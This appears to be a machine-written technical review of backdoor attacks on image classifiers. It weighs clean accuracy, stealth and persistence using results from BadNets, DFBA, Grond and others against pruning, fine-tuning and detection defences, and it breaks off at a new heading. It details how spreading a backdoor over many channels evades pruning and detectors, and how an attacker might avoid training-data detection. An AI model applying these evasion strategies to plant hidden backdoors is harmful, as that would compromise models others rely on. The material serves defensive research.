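# Tradeoffs between persistence, stealth and clean accuracy in backdoored neural networks

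## What are the three goals, and how is each one measured?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training, or afterwards by editing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, the network outputs the attacker's answer instead. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

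In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a standard detection network (Faster R-CNN) on the originals and altered copies together. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

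The attacker needs the user to accept the model (clean accuracy), the backdoor to go undetected during inspection (stealth), and the backdoor to survive whatever the user later does to the model (persistence).

### Clean accuracy, attack success and persistence

Clean accuracy, which many papers call benign accuracy, is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Gu and colleagues describe a user who holds back some validation images, which the attacker never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target a*. The attacker gains nothing by exceeding that target. Average accuracy can also stay high while accuracy on some classes drops sharply. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked accuracy for each class would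 have had reason to reject that model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. It rarely reaches zero, because even a network with no backdoor misclassifies a few triggered images. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tried to implant a backdoor in ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network) with faint random noise as the trigger. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The attempt failed, and the ASR was 1.28%. An ASR of about 1% on this dataset therefore means that the model has little or no backdoor.

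Persistence is how much of the ASR remains after a repair such as fine-tuning, pruning or distillation (training a fresh network to copy the old one's outputs). The repair can be unintentional, as when a user adapts a downloaded model to a new task. Gu and colleagues tested this case by retraining the final layers of a backdoored network for US signs on clean Swedish signs. The trigger only had to cause errors, so they reported accuracy on images with the trigger sticker, where lower accuracy means a more effective attack. Accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a Swedish network derived from a US network without a backdoor, so the backdoor had survived but its effect was weak.

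A few groups of neurons in the US network fired only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying those neurons' incoming weights by a factor k before handing the network over for retraining.

| k | Clean accuracy after retraining | Accuracy on stickered signs after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

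At k = 100 the backdoor does about twice as well by this measure, but the model loses 15.5 points of clean accuracy. This shows a clear tradeoff between persistence and clean accuracy, though only when varying k, which is a crude control.

### Who holds what

Stealth is harder to define than the other two goals, because it depends on what the defender can look at. In their survey, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, distinguish cases by what the user takes from outside:

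| The user takes in | The attacker controls | The defender holds |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | The data, the training process and the model |
| A training service | The data and the training process | The finished weights, often with a little clean data |
| A finished model, with its files | Data, training and weights | The weights, and any clean data of the defender's own |
| A finished model behind an interface | Data, training and weights | Answers to queries |

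The first row describes a data-poisoning attack. In the stricter version that most experiments use, the attacker alters only a small share of the data, and this share is called the poisoning rate. The other rows describe supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker trains or edits the model before the user receives it. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker in a lower row can do everything an attacker in a higher row can, while the defender can do less.

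A data poisoner also has to work to get each altered example into someone else's training set, while an attacker who runs the training does not. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured the poisoning rate at which a model's accuracy on the backdoor task climbs to about the halfway point of its range. For a crude patch covering 5% of the image, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached that point when 0.006% of the training data, or three images, carried the patch. Attacks with less noticeable triggers or more complicated behaviour needed higher rates. A data poisoner can therefore have to poison more examples to make an attack stealthier, and a comparison that reports only clean accuracy and ASR will not show this.

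Three tests that Xu and Koffas ran on BadNets, Gu and colleagues' attack with a fixed patch as trigger, show how much the defender's access matters. The first two, apparently run in the paper's main set-up of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, try to catch triggered images as they arrive at the finished model. Scale-up needs only query access. It amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is causing that prediction. It caught 82% of the triggered images but also flagged 33% of the ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate that few operators could accept. IBD-PSC works on a similar principle but rescales the model's parameters, which requires the weights and some clean data. It caught every triggered image and flagged 8% of ordinary ones. The third test assumes a defender who holds the CIFAR-10 training set and can intervene in training.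 This defender found all 2,500 poisoned images among the 50,000, with 1,568 false alarms.

Whether BadNets is stealthy depends on which of these defenders is checking. A buyer who receives only the weights cannot run the third test, however obvious the patch looks in the training images.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, distinguish latent stealthiness from footprints. Latent stealthiness is how hard a backdoored system would be to tell from a clean one under every relevant inspection, which nobody can observe. Footprints are measurable differences in the input, in the model's internal features or in its weights. When a defence catches an attack, it has found one footprint that it can exploit, but a miss shows very little because the footprint may lie where that defence does not search.

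Footprint measurements can also mislead, because a backdoor that failed to implant leaves hardly any footprint. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Tiny-ImageNet with BppAttack, which hides its trigger by slightly coarsening an image's colours. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 98.4% and their measure of how far triggered images shift in the model's features was 1.36. At 0.3%, the ASR fell to 4.7% and the shift to 0.049, which would look like excellent stealth if reported alone. They recommend reporting the two figures together, and any claim of stealth without an ASR deserves little weight.

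Footprint measurements also differ in what they require. The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC), an upper limit on how strongly one channel of the network can amplify a change in its input, requires only the weights. Trigger-activated change (TAC), the shift in a channel's output when the trigger appears, requires the trigger, which a real defender does not have. Spectral detectors need the poisoned training data. A researcher who has the trigger or the poisoned data may therefore measure a large footprint that a defender without them cannot.

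### The repairs and searches that defenders use

Three types of defence recur in this literature, and all work on a finished model. Xu and Koffas summarise how each operates.

Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, on the theory that the trigger activates them, and then trains the remaining network a little further. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) adds worst-case noise to the neurons' weights and prunes the neurons responsible for the backdoor. The noise tends to activate the backdoor even though the defender does not know the trigger. CLP computes a Lipschitz bound for every channel and prunes the outliers, without using any data.

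Fine-tuning continues training on a small clean dataset without changing the network's structure. Plain fine-tuning relies on the backdoor fading as the weights change. FT-SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly. It is based on the observation that neurons tied to a backdoor tend to have unusually large weights, which it shrinks.

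Trigger inversion is a search for a small input change that makes the model assign many inputs to one class. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pixel patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest. This works well on fixed patches such as the one in BadNets but can fail on triggers that warp the whole image. FeatureRE therefore searches the model's internal features, where such triggers often stand out.

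### The attacker's problem as one sum

Li and colleagues express poisoning attacks as the minimisation of a weighted sum with three terms: errors on clean inputs, failures of the trigger, and the chance that a person or a machine notices the poisoned samples. The sum has no term for repair, and its detection term covers samples only. Widening that term to the whole model and adding a fourth gives the full problem:

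$$\min_{w,\,t}\; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{trigger}}(w,t) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{detect}}(w,t) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{trigger}}(R(w),t)$$

Here w is the model's weights and t is the trigger. Each L is a loss, a number that falls as the attacker gets closer to a goal. L_clean is low when the model classifies ordinary inputs correctly, L_trigger is low when it assigns triggered inputs to the target class, and L_detect is low when a given detector with a given level of access detects nothing unusual. R is the defender's repair, R(w) is the repaired model, and the last term is low when the trigger still works on that model. The coefficients λ express how much the attacker cares about each goal relative to clean accuracy.

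Known attacks are special cases of this sum. BadNets, as Li and colleagues note, has no detection term, and its λ₁ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, about 0.05 at a poisoning rate of 5%. It also has no repair term. An attack that limits its trigger to invisible changes has in effect an infinite λ₂, with a detector that measures only the size of the change in the image. This limit only hides the trigger from the human eye. The attacker usually doesn't know which detector or repair the defender will choose, and a model that scores well on this sum for one pair may score badly for another.

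Two goals trade off at a setting when no other available setting improves one without worsening the other. These settings form the Pareto frontier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov plot it from the defender's side, with main-task accuracy on one axis and resistance to backdoors on the other. They also combine the two into one weighted objective. An engineer willing to give up 3 points of accuracy for a 100-point fall in the backdoor's success rate should put a weight of 100/(3 + 100), or about 0.97, on accuracy. With accuracy on the horizontal axis, the engineer can gain resistance without losing accuracy only where the frontier is vertical.

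Many apparent tradeoffs come from settings that are far from the Pareto frontier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched over ordinary training settings that nobody had tuned for resistance to poisoning, such as the learning rate and the choice of optimiser. They found combinations that forced an attacker to use three to five times as much poison, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

Suppose one published attack survives fine-tuning but is easy to detect, and another is hard to detect but doesn't survive fine-tuning. These results don't establish that persistence must be traded against stealth, since each designer may have optimised for only one goal. Showing that the tradeoff is forced requires a proof, or at least a serious attempt to optimise both goals together that keeps failing as their relative weights vary. Even trying every weighting can miss some of the best achievable combinations,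 because a weighted sum never selects points where the frontier bends inwards. A single attack that does well on both goals refutes the tradeoff for the model, dataset and defender in that experiment.

Gu and colleagues used a factor k to vary the strength of the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell as the backdoor got stronger. This is better evidence of a tradeoff than a comparison of two unrelated attacks. But they only rescaled a few existing neurons and did not retrain the rest of the network to recover the lost accuracy. Their table of k values therefore shows how much accuracy this method loses, but does not establish a minimum loss for a more careful attacker.

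### One row of results

Xu and Koffas ran the BadNets attack on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and a 5% poisoning rate. They then applied several repairs, each to the same kind of backdoored model. The last column shows how much clean data each repair needs, as a share of the training set.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | Clean accuracy lost | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
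| None | 93.13% | 100% | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.42% | 71.71% | 0.71 points | 5% |
| ANP | 91.60% | 1.06% | 1.53 points | 1% |
| CLP | 88.99% | 49.02% | 4.14 points | none |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.07% | 43.96% | 2.06 points | 1% |
| FT-SAM | 92.01% | 2.84% | 1.12 points | 1% |

Before any repair, the backdoored model sends every triggered image to the target class, and its clean accuracy of 93.13% would pass most acceptance checks. It is less certain how much the backdoor reduced clean accuracy. Elsewhere in the same paper a clean ResNet18 scores 94.76%, which suggests a loss of 1.63 points. Tajalli and colleagues, whose author list overlaps with that paper's, used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate and found 94.5% for BadNets against 94.7% for a clean model, a loss of 0.2 points. Training settings alone can probably account for a gap of that size. Xu and Koffas also give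 two clean accuracies, 93.43% and 94.16%, for what seems to be the same backdoored model of theirs. Differences of a point or so between separate experiments are weak evidence of how much a backdoor reduces clean accuracy.

ANP stops the attack, reducing the ASR to 1.06%, no higher than the ASR of the random-noise trigger without a working backdoor. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.53 points, or roughly 150 extra mistakes in every 10,000 images, and the defender needs about 500 clean images to use it.

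CLP gives both sides a poor result. The attacker keeps an ASR of only 49.02%, and the defender loses 4.14 points of clean accuracy, which raises the error rate on ordinary images by 60%, from 6.87% to 11.01%. CLP is attractive because it requires only the model's weights. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so sees the four-point drop in clean accuracy without knowing that the trigger still works about half the time.

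Whether 49% counts as survival depends on the convention used. Xu and Koffas set the threshold at 60% and count this as a failed attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count any non-trivial success, reasoning that even occasional misbehavior can do harm in a self-driving car or a credit decision. The second standard seems closer to what a user would care about.

The persistence of BadNets therefore depends on the repair. Its ASR after the five repairs in the table ranges from 1% to 72%. The amount of clean data available to the defender does not explain the order, since fine-pruning used the most and lowered ASR the least. BadNets was not optimised to survive pruning or any other repair, so these results, including the 1.06% ASR after ANP, do not show that a backdoor with full clean accuracy must be fragile.

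## Does spreading a backdoor over many neurons hide it and protect it from pruning?

In BadNets, training determines where in the network the backdoor ends up. An attacker who controls training can choose how concentrated the backdoor is, which affects how easily a defender can find and remove it. In a convolutional image network, the relevant unit is the channel, a set of weights that scans its input for one feature and outputs a map of where that feature occurs. Researchers in this field often call a channel a neuron. The last block of ResNet18 outputs 512 channels.

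### Two measures of concentration

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly a channel reacts to the trigger. Let f_k(x) be the output of channel k on image x, and T(x) the same image with the trigger added. Over a set D of ordinary images,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(T(x))\rVert_2$$

A channel's TAC is zero if the trigger leaves its output unchanged. Xu and Koffas plotted TAC for 512 channels in backdoored ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that a few channels had much higher values than the rest. They then deleted the channels with TAC above a cut-off. For each of ten earlier attacks, they found a cut-off that disabled the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high, so the backdoors in those models relied on channels that the ordinary task didn't need.

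The channel Lipschitz bound (UCLC) needs only the weights. If channel k turns an input z into g_k(z), a Lipschitz bound is any number L_k for which

$$\lVert g_k(z)-g_k(z')\rVert_2 \le L_k\,\lVert z-z'\rVert_2 \quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

For a channel that multiplies its input by a matrix W_k, the smallest such number is the largest singular value of the matrix, which is the most it can stretch any vector:

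$$\sigma_{\max}(W_k)=\max_{v\neq 0}\frac{\lVert W_k v\rVert_2}{\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

UCLC is an upper bound of this kind for a convolutional channel. A channel that turns a faint trigger into a strong signal must have a high UCLC, but a channel with a high UCLC may instead amplify an ordinary feature and not react to the trigger.

A made-up example shows why a concentrated backdoor is easier to detect. Suppose the trigger shifts the last layer's features by a distance of 3 standard deviations, where each of the 512 channels has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently. If the whole shift falls in one channel, that channel takes a value that fewer than one ordinary image in 700 would reach. If the shift is spread evenly, each channel moves by 3/√512, or about 0.13 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in any single channel. The output layer adds the channels up, so with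 suitable weights the 512 small shifts raise the target class's score as much as the single large one. Deleting the ten most suspicious channels would remove the whole concentrated backdoor, but only about 2% of the evenly spread backdoor's effect on the score.

The total shift is 3 standard deviations in both cases, so a test that combines all 512 channels in the right proportions would detect it equally well. Spreading the backdoor defeats only tests that examine channels one at a time.

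### One neuron per layer

In 2024, Cao and colleagues presented DFBA, an attack that concentrates the backdoor as much as possible. The attacker edits a finished model, without data or retraining, so that one neuron in each layer before the output forms a path from the trigger to the target class. Xu and Koffas count DFBA among the attacks designed to withstand defences, but it performed poorly against pruning in their tests on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10.

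The ASR fell from 100% to 0.03% after fine-pruning, 9.6% after ANP, 9.6% after CLP and 0.9% after RNP, an average of 5.0%. RNP makes the model unlearn its ordinary task and then relearn it on clean data, and prunes the neurons that this process exposes. Three of the four methods lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points. The defender can remove an isolated path with little loss of clean accuracy because the ordinary task hardly uses it.

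Fine-tuning worked less reliably against DFBA's concentrated backdoor. The average ASR afterward was 54.6%, but results ranged from 5.2% after FT-SAM and 10.1% after plain fine-tuning to 100% after both I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U). The last two methods search for inputs that mislead the model, not for a concentrated backdoor, and train the model to resist those inputs. They probably failed because their searches found something other than the real trigger.

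Tajalli and colleagues measured UCLC and TAC on newly trained ResNet18 models. In these CIFAR-10 results, each poisoned model was trained at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | UCLC, highest in any layer | TAC, last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 3.90 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 10.7 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.23 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 2.43 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 |

DFBA's UCLC is almost three times that of the clean model. A defender could notice this from the weights alone, without data or the trigger, if they knew roughly what UCLC to expect from a clean ResNet18. On VGG16, another convolutional network, UCLC was 20.7 for DFBA and 7.75 for a clean model.

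The smaller differences in the table mean much less, because UCLC and TAC each varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained four of the attacks with new random seeds. That is enough to cover the gap between BadNets or WaNet and the clean model. The measures also don't predict which ordinary attacks will survive pruning. Narcissus has a higher TAC than BadNets on this network, yet it survives far better. This may be partly because a strong input pattern also changes the channel outputs of a clean network.

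### Suppressing the channels that stand out

Xu and Koffas designed Grond to avoid concentration. It is a supply-chain attack that combines a special trigger with a change to training.

The trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes on a separate clean model. It is the single small change that best pushes images of any class towards the target class, and in the main tests it alters no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The pattern resembles features that the network already associates with the target class, so the network should need to change less to learn it than to learn an arbitrary patch. The attacker adds it only to training images that already belong to the target class, in this case birds, and leaves their labels correct.

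The change to training spreads the backdoor. After every pass through the data, the attacker computes the UCLC of each channel and replaces the weights of any channel far above its layer's average with the layer's mean weights. This repeatedly disrupts a backdoor that starts to concentrate in a few channels, and the loss on triggered images pushes training to spread it over many weaker ones. Xu and Koffas compare this with adversarial training, since the attacker repeatedly applies a defence during training so that the finished model will withstand it.

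Grond's suppression step uses the same bound as CLP, so Grond survives CLP partly by design. Its results against ANP, FT-SAM and I-BAU are more informative because those methods have other ways of choosing what to change.

### Results after pruning and fine-tuning

Xu and Koffas compared Grond with 12 earlier attacks, using 17 defences. The main tests used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the defender had the model's weights and 0 to 5% of the training data in clean form. Nine of the defences try to repair the model, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. The four pruning methods are the ones that removed DFBA. The fine-tuning methods are plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, BTI-DBF(U) and FST, which pushes the model's features away from those it learned with the backdoor.

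| Attack, poisoning rate | ASR before repair | Average ASR after pruning | Average ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| WaNet, 5% | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| AdvDoor, 5% | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Narcissus, 5% | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond, 5% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| Grond, 0.5% | 92.9% | 86.6% | 84.8% |

WaNet, which hides its trigger by slightly warping the whole image, survived repair much less well than BadNets, which uses an obvious patch. After each of the nine repairs, WaNet's ASR was at most 5%. Xu and Koffas suggest that because the attack changes the image so little, the network must react strongly to that change, which produces a few prominent channels. If they are right, making the trigger hard for people to see made WaNet easier to prune.

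Narcissus is a data-poisoning attack that, like Grond, uses a pattern built from features of the target class and leaves labels correct. It kept more than 94% ASR after three of the pruning methods, but 49.2% after ANP and 24.0% after FT-SAM. FT-SAM was the most effective repair, reducing each of the 12 earlier attacks to 24% or less. Grond at a 5% poisoning rate kept 80.1% after FT-SAM, its lowest result against any of the nine methods. FT-SAM shrinks unusually large weights, and it greatly changed a few neurons in BadNets. Xu and Koffas found no such prominent changes in Grond, whose training had already reduced the outliers.

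They also ran three of the repairs on two other datasets. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs, Grond kept an average ASR of 86.4% in ResNet18, compared with 77.6% for Narcissus. On ImageNet200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs, the averages in the newer network InceptionNeXt-Small were 92.2% for Grond and 75.3% for Narcissus.

AdvDoor complicates the ImageNet200 result. It uses Grond's trigger and target class but does not suppress any channels during training, and it averaged 86.7% there. After FT-SAM it kept 98.9%, slightly more than Grond's 95.1%, so spreading the backdoor gave no advantage in that comparison. FT-SAM may have been a weaker repair here, because Xu and Koffas shortened it after the default length cut clean accuracy on this dataset to 46.5%.

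How well the backdoor survives repair also depends on the network's design. With a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Grond kept only 16.9% ASR in DenseNet121 after FT-SAM. In VGG16 it kept 76.5% after I-BAU if the attacker computed the trigger on another VGG16, but 14.5% if the attacker used a ResNet18. For large vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels, Xu and Koffas suppressed attention heads instead and doubled the allowed strength of the trigger. Those models kept at least 85% ASR after each of three fine-tuning repairs.

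### How much of this comes from spreading?

Since Narcissus also persists fairly well without suppression, Grond's persistence might come from its trigger alone. To test this, Xu and Koffas trained InceptionNeXt on CIFAR-10 using the same trigger, both with and without the suppression step.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after CLP | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 87.81% | 96.81% | 96.57% | 2.37% |
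| Trigger and suppression | 87.06% | 96.86% | 96.87% | 92.02% |

Suppression raises the ASR after FT-SAM by almost 90 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.75 points. Clean accuracy can vary that much between training runs, so the true loss could be close to zero. CLP fails on this network even without suppression, so suppression helps only against fine-tuning on this network. The comparison with AdvDoor on ResNet18 also suggests that suppression helps the backdoor survive. AdvDoor, which uses the same trigger as Grond but no suppression, kept 6.1% ASR after CLP and 1.2% after FT-SAM, while Grond kept 87.9% and 80.1%. The two attacks may also differ in other details of training.

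Suppression alone isn't enough. Xu and Koffas kept Grond's training method but replaced the trigger with a small picture of a car pasted onto the images. Across four versions on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 70% after CLP but fell to between 7% and 31% after FT-SAM. In another test, they kept Grond's trigger but put it on images of every class and changed the labels to the target. FT-SAM cut this version's ASR from 100% to zero at a 5% poisoning rate, but at 0.5% the ASR was still 99.0% afterward. The researchers suspect that the false labels weaken the link between what ordinary images show and their true classes. But the swing from 0 to 99% also suggests that single training runs are unreliable here.

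Adding the suppression step to earlier attacks raised the attack success rate after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. WaNet and two other attacks with faint triggers gained little. This fits the idea that some triggers are too weak to work without a few strong channels.

An attacker who can only poison the data cannot use the suppression step. Xu and Koffas tried to imitate its effect by adding the trigger to some images from the other classes and keeping their correct labels, to weaken the link between trigger and target. This mostly weakened the backdoor. In the version with the fewest such images, the ASR was 90.8% before repair and 5.8% after CLP. So far, attackers have needed control over training to make a backdoor more persistent by spreading it over many neurons.

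### Persistence and stealth together

Neuron-level detectors and pruning methods both depend on finding channels that stand out, which detectors report and pruning methods delete. An attacker who keeps any channel from standing out therefore defeats both with the same change. The detection and repair terms in the previous section's weighted sum then fall together, at least for detectors and repairs of this kind. This is why Grond can gain both persistence and stealth with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

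Xu and Koffas designed two of their tests with Grond in mind. In the first, they gave the defender the exact trigger and pruned the channels with the highest TAC. This had removed the ten earlier backdoors cleanly, but with Grond clean accuracy fell as well, because the backdoor used channels that the ordinary task needed. In the second, they added random noise to the parameters of the model's normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 84.3%, while the ASR rose to 99.7%.

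They also trained 20 ResNet18 models with Grond backdoors on CIFAR-10 at each of three poisoning rates, and gave five model detectors the weights and some clean images.

| Detector | Detected at 5% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tabor | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unicorn | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
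| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All five detectors rely on trigger inversion, so they don't test individual channels directly. The comparison has no clean models, so it is unclear whether five detections out of 20 exceeds the false-alarm rate. The ablation covered only repairs, so it doesn't show how much of Grond's evasion of these detectors is due to its spread-out backdoor and how much to its trigger's resemblance to the target class. Plots of the model's features provide some evidence for spreading, since triggered images mixed better with real birds when training included suppression.

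Grond also mostly evaded Scale-up and IBD-PSC, the two detectors that inspect incoming images. At the 5% poisoning rate, Scale-up flagged 24% of triggered images and 18% of ordinary ones, while IBD-PSC flagged no triggered images.

Grond evades IBD-PSC when the detector is used as designed, but at low poisoning rates the detector's scores still separate triggered images from ordinary ones well. The AUC of these scores is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5. For Grond, the AUC was 0.57 at a 5% poisoning rate, but 0.06 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.5%. At the two lower rates, triggered images were usually rated less suspicious than ordinary ones, so a defender who reversed the scores would get an AUC of about 0.94 or 0.89.

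### A detector that holds the training data

Spreading the backdoor through the weights does not hide the poisoned images. CT, the training-data detector from the previous section that found every poisoned BadNets image, trains its own model on the suspect dataset mixed with batches of clean images that carry random labels. The random labels destroy the model's ability to recognise ordinary images but leave the link between a patch and its target class intact, because the clean images contain no patch. CT then flags every training image whose label the model still predicts correctly.

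Xu and Koffas ran CT on Grond's poisoned versions of CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Ordinary images flagged | ASR of the Grond model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 of 47,500 | 99.4% |
| 2.5% | 115 of 1,250 | 7,220 of 48,750 | 95.8% |
| 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 of 49,500 | 92.5% |
| 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 of 49,750 | 92.9% |
| 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 of 49,850 | 90.1% |

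At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the bird images carry the trigger, and CT finds nearly all of them. At 2.5% it does worse than random guessing, flagging 9% of the poisoned images and 15% of the clean ones. Xu and Koffas attribute the failure to the trigger resembling real bird features, so that the random labels destroy it along with those features. At 5% the trigger may be strong enough to survive. They also shortened one stage of CT to save computing time, so a full run might find more poisoned images.

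An attacker who wants to avoid CT therefore has to poison fewer images, which slightly reduces persistence in these results. Lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.5% reduces the average ASR by 5.1 points after pruning and by 8.6 points after fine-tuning. Most of this loss occurs before any repair, since the initial ASR is also 5.1 points lower. At 1%, where CT already misses more than half of the poisoned images, the average ASR is 92.6% after pruning, no worse than at 5%, and 88.3% after fine-tuning.

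Few defenders who face Grond could run CT, because it requires the full poisoned training set and the ability to train on it. A company that collects outside data and trains its own model has both, but it would not include Grond's suppression step in its training, so it would face a different and probably weaker attack. A buyer of finished weights, or an auditor, could demand the training data from the supplier, but a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean copy.

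### Weights that look too quiet

Suppression may itself make a backdoored model detectable. Tajalli and colleagues found that Grond's highest UCLC was below that of a clean ResNet18 on three of four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean model | Grond, higher poisoning rate | Grond, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.09 | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.92 | 3.78 | 4.10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
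| Imagenette | 5.31 | 3.14 | 3.73 |

They treat zero as the ideal value, so on their scale a lower UCLC always means a smaller footprint. A defender could instead run a two-sided test and flag models whose channels are unusually strong or weak. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, Grond's UCLC at the higher rate is about 41% below the clean model's. If clean models vary by the 17% that Tajalli and colleagues measured for other attacks, this is roughly two and a half standard deviations. That would justify a closer look, but would not prove anything about a single model. The test would not detect Grond on Tiny-ImageNet.

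The test might also flag models that have no working backdoor. At the 0.3% poisoning rate on Imagenette, Grond's ASR was only 1.8%, so the backdoor had failed to implant, yet the UCLC was still 30% below the clean value. The low UCLC therefore seems to come from the suppression step. An honest developer who limited large weights for some other reason could produce the same result. An attacker who knew about the test could also suppress channels less aggressively and aim for a normal UCLC, though this might make the backdoor less persistent.

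### Repairs that do not look for single neurons

Two repair methods that other groups published in 2025 drop the assumption that a backdoor has its own separate neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) allows most channels to serve both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The method learns a pruning mask and its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and the inverse should do the opposite. Both masks keep the shared channels and differ only in a small selected group. Dunnett and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier pruning methods. Grond's design would be a hard case for it, because a backdoor mostly in shared channels leaves the mask little to remove.

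The second method comes from researchers at NTT. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate TAC in the layer before the output without having the trigger. For each class k they look for the shortest vector s that, added to the features h_i of every clean image i, makes the model choose class k:

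$$s_k=\arg\min_{s}\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(h_i+s)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

Here w_j holds the output layer's weights for class j, and the condition means that class k scores at least as high as every other class. A backdoor tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the other images, so that class's vector should be unusually short. After finding such a class, the defender fine-tunes the model to answer correctly even when the vector is present.

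This method measures the length of the whole shift. In the earlier example, the shift is 3 standard deviations long whether it is in one channel or spread over 512, so spreading would not shorten or hide it. Iwahana and colleagues tested the method against six attacks on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and a defender who had the model's weights and 5% of the training data. The average ASR fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. WaNet's ASR fell to 0.5%.

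Grond is not among the six attacks in their main experiments, and the result may not carry over to it. Grond's trigger already resembles the target class, so training may not have to move the boundary much. I-BAU and adversarial training don't depend on finding single neurons either, and both failed to remove Grond. In Xu and Koffas's tests on ResNet18, it kept 93.9% ASR after I-BAU and 89.7% after adversarial training, which also lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

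The same repair can also give very different results in different laboratories. After RNP, WaNet's ASR was 3.2% in Xu and Koffas's tests and 87.8% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, both on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. For Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the photograph, the ASR after ANP was 0.3% and 91.1%, respectively. The two groups used different poisoning rates and amounts of clean data, and probably tuned the repairs differently. The team that designed Grond measured its persistence itself, mostly with the repairs at their default settings. A defender who tuned FT-SAM or ANP for a particular model might remove more of the backdoor than the team's tests did.

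## Does hiding from spectral detectors weaken the backdoor?

A company that trains its own model on outside data can pass every training image through the network and record the features from one of the last layers. In ResNet18, these features make each image a point in a 512-dimensional space. A spectral detector looks for poisoned images along the directions in which these points vary most. Spreading the backdoor over many neurons, as Grond does, does not protect it from this test. An attacker must poison fewer images or shift their features less to escape detection, and either change could weaken the backdoor.

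### How Spectral Signatures scores an image

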